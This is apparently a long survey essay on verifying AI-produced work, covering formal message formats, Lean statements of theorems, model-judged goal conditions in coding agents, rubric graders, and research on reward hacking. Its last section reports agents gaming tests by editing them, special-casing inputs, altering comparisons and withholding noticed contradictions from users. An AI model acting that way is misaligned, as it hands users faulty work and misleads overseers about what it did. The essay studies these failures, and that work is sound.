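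Even so, 3DGen worked well for a 2024 system, and network formats have advantages that most requests lack. People write internet standards so that programmers who have never met can build software that works together, so they must settle questions that a prompt leaves open. The outcome is also easy to observe, since a parser either accepts a string of bytes or rejects it.

The language also matters. The 3D manual is only about 2,000 lines long, so an agent can consult all of it. Because the language can express little besides message formats, a solver can feasibly answer questions such as whether two descriptions ever disagree, which is usually infeasible for general programs. EverParse generates the code, so the model doesn't have to write a proof and has no verifier to get around.

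Wireshark, which other people wrote independently for the same formats, is probably the hardest advantage to reproduce. Its mistakes are unlikely to be the same as a language model's, so it can catch misreadings that two models might share. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that small, analyzable languages could help with other kinds of programming too. Cedar is such a language for permissions. But a shop that wants its refund policy in Cedar has no independent program to check the policy against.

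## Mathematical theorems: checking that the Lean statement says what was meant

In mathematics, machines and people can divide the work almost cleanly. If a machine checks the proof, people only have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which can save a great deal of reading. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026. The statement of the theorem fits on one line, while the proof has 13 million lines of Lean, which an AI wrote in 11 days.

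According to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), the main risk is in translating the theorem into Lean. If someone translates it incorrectly, Lean may verify a proof of a different theorem, just as Dafny can verify a program against the wrong specification. Lean's own checker can also have bugs, and its developers had to fix a serious one in 2026.

### Putting a conjecture into Lean

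A Lean statement lists the objects involved, the assumptions about them and the conclusion. Take the claim that a number equal to its own reciprocal must be 1 or −1:

```
theorem own_reciprocal (x : ℝ) (h : 1 / x = x) :
    x = 1 ∨ x = -1 := by
  sorry
```

Here `x : ℝ` introduces a real number, `h` is the assumption, and the second line is the conclusion, in which `∨` means "or". The word `sorry` stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet.

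The claim is true on paper, where zero has no reciprocal and so doesn't come up, but it is false in Lean. Division in Lean has to return a value for every pair of numbers, and mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, sets division by zero to zero. So 1/0 = 0, and x = 0 satisfies the assumption but not the conclusion. Adding the hypothesis `(hx : x ≠ 0)` repairs the statement.

The same convention can turn a false claim into a true one:

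```
theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

This means that some number has a reciprocal of zero. That is false in ordinary mathematics, but Lean accepts the proof, which consists of the number 0 and an instruction to simplify.

A mistake that makes a theorem false tends to reveal itself, because nobody can prove the result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives this example:

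```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A Lean statement that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n > 2 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement compiles but can't be proved. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous because, as with any check that is too weak, a proof can pass without establishing what was meant.

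### Autoformalization since 2022

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a general language model could do some of this translation. OpenAI's Codex perfectly translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. The researchers also used machine-translated statements to train a proof-searching program, which raised its success rate on a standard benchmark from 29.6% to 35.2%. Imperfect translations are good enough for this training because the program can learn from any valid proof, even if the theorem isn't the one intended.

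Since then, models have progressed from translating single statements to whole proofs. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to roughly 500,000 lines. In September 2025, Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem with an AI that needed human guidance whenever it got stuck. In March 2026, the company announced an automatic formalization of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions, also about 500,000 lines long.

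Because these theorems are famous, many people can tell whether the Lean version is right. Far fewer can check a new conjecture or a lemma in a long paper, so researchers have looked for ways to measure automatically how faithful a Lean statement is to the original.

### Testing whether a translation is faithful

The easiest test is whether Lean accepts the statement as well formed. Lean checks that every symbol applies to the right type of object, so it would reject an attempt to add a number to a triangle. This catches garbled output but not the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *ProofNet* (2023), Codex translated 13.4% of a set of undergraduate exercises correctly. Adding similar statements from the library to its prompt raised the share of translations that Lean accepted from 23.7% to 45.2%, but raised the share that were correct only to 16.1%.

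A better test, which VerusEval used for contracts, is to try to prove the translation equivalent to an expert's reference. For example, one version of Fermat's Last Theorem might require a, b and c to be positive, while another requires only a and b to be. The two are equivalent because if a and b are positive, then aⁿ + bⁿ is too, so c can't be zero.

This test is useless for theorems, though, if the prover can use any proof. Any two true statements imply each other, because the prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion directly. Now that Lean has a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, anyone can show that it is "equivalent" to 2 + 2 = 4. Researchers therefore restrict the prover to a few simple steps, which are enough to rearrange a statement but not to prove a hard theorem from scratch. This restriction also makes the test miss some real equivalences.

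Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2025) refined this kind of test in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, and found that it agreed well with human judgments. The best method they tried translated 45.1% of undergraduate statements correctly. Models did worse on research mathematics unless they received the relevant definitions. Current models probably do considerably better.

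The references have faults too. *ReForm* (2025) found errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of the expert-written formal statements it examined, so a model can lose points for a correct translation, as happened with the Rust contracts in VerusEval. An open conjecture that nobody has formalized has no reference, so someone has to read the Lean statement or test it by proving consequences that the intended version should have.

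### Erdős problem 124

A Lean statement can also perfectly match a source that contains a mistake. On November 30, 2025, news spread that Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, had solved problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions. Aristotle had produced a complete Lean proof.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1, and here 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 is exactly 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of the bases. In the version that Aristotle proved, each base's powers start with d⁰ = 1, so three bases provide three ones:

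1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

With the ones included, the question has a short proof. Let N be any number in the ordered list. For each base d, the powers before N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the totals for all the bases add up to at least N − 1. Each number in the list is therefore at most one more than the sum of everything before it. By a known result, Brown's criterion, every positive integer is then a sum of terms from the list.

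In the harder version, the powers start with d itself. The list for 3, 4 and 7 becomes 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, and no combination adds up to 5, 6 or 8. Each base's total is now smaller by 1, so the bound falls by the number of bases and the argument fails. The bases also can't all share a factor, because if they were all even, for example, every sum would be even.

Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out the restriction in two of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, pointed out that the original paper asked the harder question. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that nobody had noticed how easy the omission made the problem until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran Aristotle on it.

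The Lean community had been suspicious from the start. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the community's chat site, Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement before everyone got excited. He suspected a fault in the formal version that Google DeepMind had published. Alexeev, however, believed that Aristotle's version faithfully captured the conjecture on the website, and even strengthened it. The fault that made the problem easy was in the website's English wording, so finding it took someone who knew the problem's history, and comparing the Lean statement with the website wouldn't have revealed it.

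Epoch AI, a research group, has since built a benchmark from 68 Erdős problems. It asks for proofs in Lean because checking prose proofs takes too much expert labor. A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a Lean statement that mishandles zero could let the model "refute" a conjecture that is still open.

### Hundreds of statements to read

OpenAI released a batch of AI-written results in August 2026. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model that found the results also formalized the arguments in Lean. A file in the release lists the twelve main formal statements, so anyone checking the translation can read those instead of 249 pages, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so a misreading shared by the model and the reviewing agents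 could have survived.

By November, OpenAI had published a larger autumn release, in which Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and Xena's author suspects that some of the formalizations were unfinished. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Someone who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily assume that the check covered the conjecture.

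A tool called Comparator, like Ma and colleagues' audit of Dafny programs, stops an AI from swapping in an easier theorem. It confirms that the submitted proof proves the statement in a trusted file. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the conditions for this guarantee, including that Lean's core checker is correct. But Comparator doesn't check that the trusted statement says what was meant, so it will approve a proof of Corollary 5.4 if that is the statement in the file.

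Reading the statement can also be a large job. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions, which people have checked carefully, but research often needs others. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Xena's author has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked those of the "sporadic" groups, the 26 that fit no general pattern.

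According to Xena, the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition replaced one of the sporadic groups with something else, the real group would be missing, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But this argument works only for errors that shorten the list, because a definition that accidentally let in extra groups would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

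### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis is that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

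Lean could check this only after someone had defined what an algorithm is, what counts as a step and how a problem is written as input. These definitions are easy to get wrong. For instance, if the definition of a step let a machine do unlimited work, a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would be trivial. The definitions are also tedious to work with. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes a proof that depends on a machine being able to combine strings of bits quickly. This is so obvious that he left it out of an earlier account of the proof, but it is very complicated to formalize.

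OpenAI's Lean statement and its paper give different bounds. As Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the bound in Lean is slightly weaker. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, compares the two. Apart from smaller factors, the number of steps is 2 raised to a constant times:

| Source | Exponent |
|---|---|
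| Paper | *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*) |
| Lean statement | *n* · (log log *n*)² / √(log *n*) |

For any positive *c*, both exponents fall below *cn* once *n* is large enough, so either bound refutes the hypothesis. The Lean proof answers the question in the paper's title but doesn't verify the paper's sharper bound.

Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, checked the formal statement within a day. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider concludes that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. Szeider also worked out when the algorithm starts to beat exhaustive search, which tries every combination of values. The version with the paper's main bound just does exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size. This doesn't undermine the theorem, which concerns growth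 rates, but it shows that a formal statement can be correct and still be far from what someone wants in practice. For example, someone who asked an agent for a faster 3-SAT solver and accepted this theorem as the check would have got an algorithm that, on any input they could use, only does exhaustive search.

*OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that, before publishing, OpenAI also asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand, verify and release the result. Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. They signed no confidentiality agreements and received no payment. Impagliazzo found the first version unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one for release. They also planned a fully human-readable proof, an online review meeting before the end of the year and an in-person one in 2027.

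Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and Anthropic released its own. These proofs are also useful evidence about the Lean statement, because they reach the same conclusion in ordinary mathematical language, without relying on OpenAI's formal definitions.

### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

The same day, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. This statement was much harder to judge. Physicists have used the theory for decades, but proving that it exists requires defining exactly what counts as a quantum field theory and what makes one Yang–Mills.

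OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five experts: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. On November 3, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they explained that they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal version agreed with the informal one. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee put the proof on GitHub on November 10.

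The proof was valid, but the theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim didn't establish that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory. In their statement of November 25, Douglas, Gross and colleagues call it "initially a bit too weak" for that purpose. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, so OpenAI's model had built the right object.

The committee's statement doesn't describe the tests, but earlier work by one of its members illustrates the difficulty. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to construct a "free" quantum field theory in four dimensions, one whose particles never interact, and proves that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. A theorem that said only that some four-dimensional theory satisfies those axioms could therefore be proved with the free theory, without constructing Yang–Mills. The theorem has to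 include what distinguishes Yang–Mills from simpler theories, and a reader has to know the subject well to notice if something is missing.

Few requests will get reviewers as qualified as Jaffe and Douglas. Jaffe helped devise the axioms that Douglas and colleagues used, and Douglas had already formalized a field theory in Lean. The committee argues from its experience for holding such material for a short, fixed period, so that the proof can be released with an account of what it establishes. But many researchers had objected to the delay, and the committee decided that the physics community should set the policy. On November 25, the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems.

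## Claude Code's goal command: conditions judged by a second model

A test, a Cedar rule and a Lean statement each require someone to translate a request, and the translation can be wrong. Another option is to keep the condition in plain language and have a model decide whether it holds.

When a user sets a goal in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model judges whether the goal's conditions are met. The `/goal` command first appears in Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026), a summary of that week's releases.

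### Three verdicts

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains the procedure. The user types the command followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters, such as `/goal all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean`. The condition doubles as the instruction, so the agent starts work at once. Each time the agent finishes a turn, when it would normally hand control back to the user, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default one from Anthropic's Haiku family. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

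- "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the agent takes the reason as guidance.
- "Met" clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" means that the condition can never hold. It clears the goal and records it as failed.

The evaluator does not run commands or open files, so it sees the output of a test only if the agent ran the test during the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate.

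Users can limit a run by adding "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Read literally, the condition is then met after 20 turns even if the tests fail, so "met" may only mean that the agent ran out of turns. The user has to read the stated reason to find out why the condition was met.

Since August 2026, Claude can also propose a condition for the user to accept or decline, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.227* (2026).

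### One condition, step by step

Anthropic recommends that a condition name a measurable end state, a way to prove it and anything that must not change. This one has all three:

```
every test in test/auth passes, npm test exits 0,
and no other test file is modified
```

The proof is an exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, with 0 meaning success. Suppose the agent is repairing a login function. A careful evaluator should respond to the evidence roughly like this:

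| What the conversation shows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent edited the code and reports that the tests should now pass | Not yet met, because no test has run |
| `npm test` ran and two tests failed | Not yet met |
| `npm test` exited 0, and then the agent edited the code again | Not yet met, because the result is out of date |
| `npm test` exited 0 after the last edit, but nothing lists the changed files | Debatable |
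| The same, with a list of changed files that includes no test outside `test/auth` | Met |

The fourth case is debatable because the conversation contains the agent's own edits, and the evaluator might conclude from them that no other test changed. But an agent can also change files through shell commands, such as a formatter that rewrites a whole folder, and the output of these commands doesn't always list the files they changed.

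The word "other" is also ambiguous. It probably means tests outside `test/auth`, which would let the agent edit the tests inside that folder, even by deleting a failing assertion. The user might instead have meant every test except one that the agent was supposed to update. Neither reading protects all the tests meant to verify the repair. If the task doesn't require changing any tests, the condition "no test file is modified" would protect them all.

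### The same condition as a script

A short program can establish both the exit code and which files changed. Claude Code can run one as a Stop hook, a command that it runs whenever the agent finishes responding. In fact, `/goal` is itself a Stop hook, with a model in place of the program. For this condition, the script could be:

```
npm test >&2 || exit 2
git diff --quiet "$START" -- test ':!test/auth' || {
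  echo "A test file outside test/auth has changed" >&2
  exit 2
}
```

The first line runs the tests. If they fail, the script ends with exit code 2, which makes Claude Code keep the agent working and pass it the error output. The remaining lines compare the files in `test`, except those in `test/auth`, with `$START`, the version saved before the agent began. A list of uncommitted changes would be less reliable because it would be empty once the agent had committed its work.

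The script runs the tests itself, so its verdict doesn't depend on an out-of-date result or an optimistic report. It gives the same verdict every time on the same files, unless the tests themselves are erratic. Writing it takes some care, because `npm test` usually exits with code 1 when tests fail, and Anthropic explains that most hooks block only on code 2. A hook containing only `npm test` would therefore let the agent stop with failing tests. Claude Code also overrides a Stop hook that has blocked eight times in a row without the agent using a tool in between, so even a correct script can't guarantee that the tests pass before the agent stops.

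The script can't decide whether a change inside `test/auth` was legitimate. The agent may have updated a test because the user asked for new behavior, or weakened it to make it pass. Anthropic's other example goals also vary in whether a program can check them. A program can easily check that every file is below a size limit, but not that an implementation satisfies a design document. If the goal is for a changelog to have an entry for every pull request merged this week, a program can look for the pull request numbers, but a reader has to judge whether each entry describes the change.

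Claude Code also has an option between the two, called an agent hook, in which a model can read files and run commands for up to 50 turns before it gives a verdict. Anthropic describes these hooks as experimental and recommends scripts for production work.

### Codex decides for itself

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, got its own `/goal` command about two weeks earlier, on April 30. Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026) describes a loop that continues until Codex judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* adds that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition. Neither OpenAI page mentions a separate evaluator.

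Codex can rerun the tests and open the files before it decides, which Claude Code's evaluator can't do. But Codex is judging its own work, and Yang and colleagues found that agents often report their own work inaccurately.

The security company Trail of Bits used Codex's goals to search for bugs in widely used open-source software. In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), the company's engineers say that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when they explicitly asked it to read everything. They built aicov, a tool that records which lines Codex has read. One of their worst goals was to "find bugs" in a project, because Codex had no way to determine when it had finished and kept reporting bugs with no practical effect.

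They used a fixed check where one was available. For example, a rule for detecting a known vulnerability had to flag the vulnerable version of the code but not the repaired one. For possible new bugs in the Rust compiler, they had two different models judge whether each was a genuine security risk. A bug went forward only if both models judged that it was, and a person made the final selection.

### Do plain-language tests give the same result twice?

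*On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (Salva and Taguelmimt, 2025) studies agents that carry out website tests written in ordinary language. In one test, the agent has to open a university's site, click through to the news page and check that it has links containing the term "ARTEMIS". The agent returns pass or fail, or inconclusive if it can't carry out a step.

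Salva and Taguelmimt conclude that any plain-language test can be too strict, because the wording may be ambiguous and the model may make mistakes. They therefore accept tests that rarely reject correct applications. They require the agent to succeed at each kind of step at least 93.32% of the time, the "three sigma" level from industrial quality control.

They ran the tests 20 times with each of eight open models, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Only the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, met the threshold, with an average accuracy of at least 98% on every kind of step. Qwen 3 14B scored 78% on navigation and 84% on assertions. Part of the problem was ambiguous wording, such as "present 4 times", which some models interpreted as exactly four and others as at least four. The same model could change its interpretation between runs.

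The threshold is also lower than it sounds, because it applies to individual steps and a test has many. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 93.32% of steps right will complete a ten-step test without error only 50% of the time. At 98% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time.

Today's models should be much better at this than Llama 3.1, released in 2024. But errors can accumulate in the same way under `/goal`, because the evaluator gives a verdict after every turn and one mistaken "met" ends the work. If an evaluator made this mistake at random on 2% of turns, it would stop a third of unfinished runs within 20 turns. A mistaken "not yet met" usually just adds another turn. Real errors are probably not random, and a condition as clear as an exit code should produce few of them.

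The study also shows why repeatability isn't enough. Qwen 3 14B was highly predictable, but on some tests it was predictably wrong.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of plain-language criteria that a model scores one by one. In May 2026, Anthropic made rubrics available as acceptance checks in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* gives the example of a spreadsheet that values the retailer Costco. One criterion requires revenue projections for at least five years, and another requires growth assumptions to be "explicitly stated and reasonable". A separate grader scores the file and explains what falls short, and the agent then revises its work. The limit is three iterations by default and can be raised to 20. Unlike the `/goal` evaluator, this grader examines the work itself. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own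 tests, this process raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop.

The best models now judge such criteria about as accurately as individual people do. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 pairs of a criterion and an agent's work, either a research report or the full record of a coding session. Two groups of people labelled every pair independently, agreeing on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the disagreements. They then scored 18 models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones, so guessing scores 50.

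| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| People, before settling disagreements | 94.5 | 90.5 |

Coding sessions were harder, probably because they were about seven times as long and included failed attempts and repairs. In one example, condensed from a real case, a user asks an agent for a secret key, and the criterion is that the agent must not reveal its hidden instructions. The agent refuses but cites one of those instructions as its reason, which breaks the criterion. The judge still passes the response because it looks like a proper refusal.

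These scores matter for `/goal` because its evaluator is a small model that reads coding sessions, on which small models did especially badly. Peng and colleagues didn't test Haiku, but *PRBench* (2025) did, on rubrics for professional tasks. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.589 between two experts, 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.535 between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the experts.

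Peng and colleagues had also removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached. Users' own criteria get no such screening, and how often models agree with experts varies widely by type of criterion. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), models agreed with experts 78–84% of the time on whether a research plan addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% on whether its execution was clear. The models usually agreed when experts found a violation, but they also rejected work that the experts accepted. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that allowing partial credit lowered agreement by about 20 percentage points compared with a simple yes or no, which is the kind of verdict a gate needs.

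Rewriting unclear criteria may make judging models agree more with one another without bringing them closer to human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the criteria that five judging models disagreed about most. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts didn't measurably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

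Comparing the judge with people works better, but takes more effort than most people would put into a condition they type once. *Trace2Eval* (2026) gave a judging model the same rubric that human reviewers used for coding agents' work, and found that the model's scores didn't match the reviewers' closely enough. Several rounds of refining the model's instructions against the human scores brought it to human-level agreement on several of the rubric's dimensions.

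### No translation, but a new reading every turn

Keeping the user's own words avoids some of the errors that come from compiling them into rules. A model reading the whole airline policy, for example, might have allowed the cabin upgrades that NOMOS's compiled rule blocked. But in VeriGuard's security tests, a model's judgment usually interfered more with agents' work than compiled rules did.

The evaluator still has to interpret the condition, and it does so again after every turn. If a script is based on a wrong interpretation of the request, it applies the same one every time, so someone can find the mistake in the code and fix it permanently. Kiro asks the developer when its translations of a requirement differ, but Claude Code's evaluator chooses an interpretation without asking, and the user may discover which one only by reading the evaluator's reasons.

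Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, warns against goals such as working until a design is "good", because they don't specify who decides or how. Osmani's example requires the output of Lighthouse, a tool that measures web pages, to show a score of at least 92. A script could check that score directly, so following the advice makes model-judged conditions dependable but also removes much of the need for a model. Typing a one-sentence condition is still easier than writing a hook.

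A precise condition can still leave something out. Osmani describes an agent that accepts a page's speed after measuring only the desktop version, when the user cares about phones. If the condition only requires the page to load within two seconds, the evaluator may well accept the fast desktop result. A script could also test only the desktop version, but its author would at least have had to choose which version to measure.

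## Agents that pass the tests without meeting the request

An agent that measures only the desktop version of a page has probably overlooked something. But agents also game checks, meaning they make a check pass without meeting the request it stands for. For example, an agent can write a program that returns the answers the tests expect without computing them. Research papers usually call this "reward hacking" or "cheating".

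Gaming is hard to measure because a passing result looks the same whether the agent met the request or gamed the tests. Some researchers use tests that can't be passed legitimately, so that every pass is suspect. Others hold back a second set of tests that a legitimate solution should also pass.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written request. In the simplest example, the agent is asked for a function, `is_prime`, that reports whether a number is prime. An ordinary test would be `assert is_prime(7)`, and the altered test is `assert not is_prime(7)`. A correct function fails the altered test, so an agent that passes must have made an exception for 7 or interfered with the test.

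They used two kinds of alteration:

| Alteration | Original test | Altered tests |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | `f(2) == 4` | `f(2) == 5` |
| Conflicting | `f(2) == 4` | `f(2) == 4` and `f(2) == 5` |

An agent can pass a one-off alteration by adding an exception for a single input. That doesn't work for a conflicting alteration, because an ordinary function doesn't return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

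A language model altered the tests for 103 hard programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. To confirm that the SWE-bench alterations worked, the researchers ran the altered tests on the developers' fix and on the unchanged code, and dropped any that either version passed. They couldn't do this for the contest problems, which came without standard solutions. The researchers told agents not to modify the tests and to stop if they found one that contradicted the request, so an agent that followed these instructions would score 0%.

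GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. The setup may explain part of the difference, since agents had tools for editing files on SWE-bench but could only submit code on the contest problems. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the contest half with newer models and found pass rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5, and no passes on conflicting tests.

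Zhong and colleagues sorted the gaming into four kinds:

- editing the tests
- treating a tested input as a special case
- changing how the program compares values, so that a comparison succeeds when it should fail
- remembering earlier calls, so that the program can answer the same question differently the next time

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes subtler methods, such as tailoring a patch to the file names and sample inputs in the visible tests, or to how the benchmark will grade it.

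Some passes on impossible tasks are worse than others. An agent that makes an exception for 7 delivers a function that gives the wrong answer for 7, but Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) point out in *EvilGenie* that many of the agents had corrected a faulty test, which is arguably what a user would want. In one case, an altered test required a copied object to hold a different value from the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement and explained in a comment why the two values had to match. It disobeyed the instruction to leave the tests alone, but its program may still have met the request.

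### Instructions that leave the priority open

Small changes in wording greatly affected how often agents gamed the tests. On the conflicting contest problems, the loosest instructions told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests without modifying them. The strictest told them to stop and explain any faulty test, and not to shape the code around it. With the strictest wording, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The wording did not significantly affect the models' performance on the original problems.

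Under the loosest wording, an agent can meet only one of two conflicting requirements. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested how much of the gaming comes from this conflict. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task description. For example, one task was to recognize palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They instructed agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and told them the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

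| Model | Episodes with gaming |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |

The researchers then added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. With this sentence, no model gamed a test in any of the 280 episodes, including two further models that had gamed tests 69% and 100% of the time without it. Threats of shutdown and mentions of repeated failure had no reliable effect.

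Much of the gaming in this experiment came from instructions that didn't specify which requirement mattered more. This doesn't fully excuse the agents, because the reasoning of the three models that gamed the tests identified the contradiction in 95% of episodes, but the models clearly disclosed it in only 27%. A user would usually have received a faulty function without a clear warning.

A sentence in the instructions can also make gaming more common. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on contest problems with one faulty test, under instructions that forbade gaming it. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone gamed the test, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Any honest description of a system that accepts code based on tests contains a similar sentence,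 so it would be sensible to add what to do if a test is wrong.

Vaid also let agents see their teammates' work. After seeing a gamed solution marked as accepted, 94% of agents gamed the test too, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting gamed solutions helped less than warning agents about the test. When a reviewing model rejected nearly every gamed solution, 59 of 172 agents who saw one still gamed the test. A warning from another agent that the test was faulty worked better, but not reliably once a gamed solution had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted gamed solution.

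Most of these agents worked on short functions. On SWE-bench, the wording of the instructions mattered less, and even under strict instructions GPT-5 gamed more than half of the tasks whose tests conflicted with the request.

### Hidden tests and a way to report a broken task

Zhong and colleagues also changed what agents could see and do. For GPT-5 on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the results were:

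| Setup | Gaming rate |
|---|---|
| Looser instructions | 66% |
| Strict instructions | 54% |
| Strict instructions and a way to report a broken task | 9% |
| Strict instructions and hidden tests | Near 0% |

Hiding the tests also reduced the number of original tasks that agents solved. The audits of SWE-bench found that tests often contain details that the request leaves out. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them without reducing the agents' honest performance. This helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1, which gamed tests mainly by editing them, but it didn't stop agents from writing special cases or altering comparisons.

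Agents could report a broken task by submitting a short code that requested human help and ended the run. Without this option, an agent that stopped could only finish with a failure. The option cut o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on the original tasks, but it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Someone has to respond to the reports, though, or the agent's work stays unfinished.

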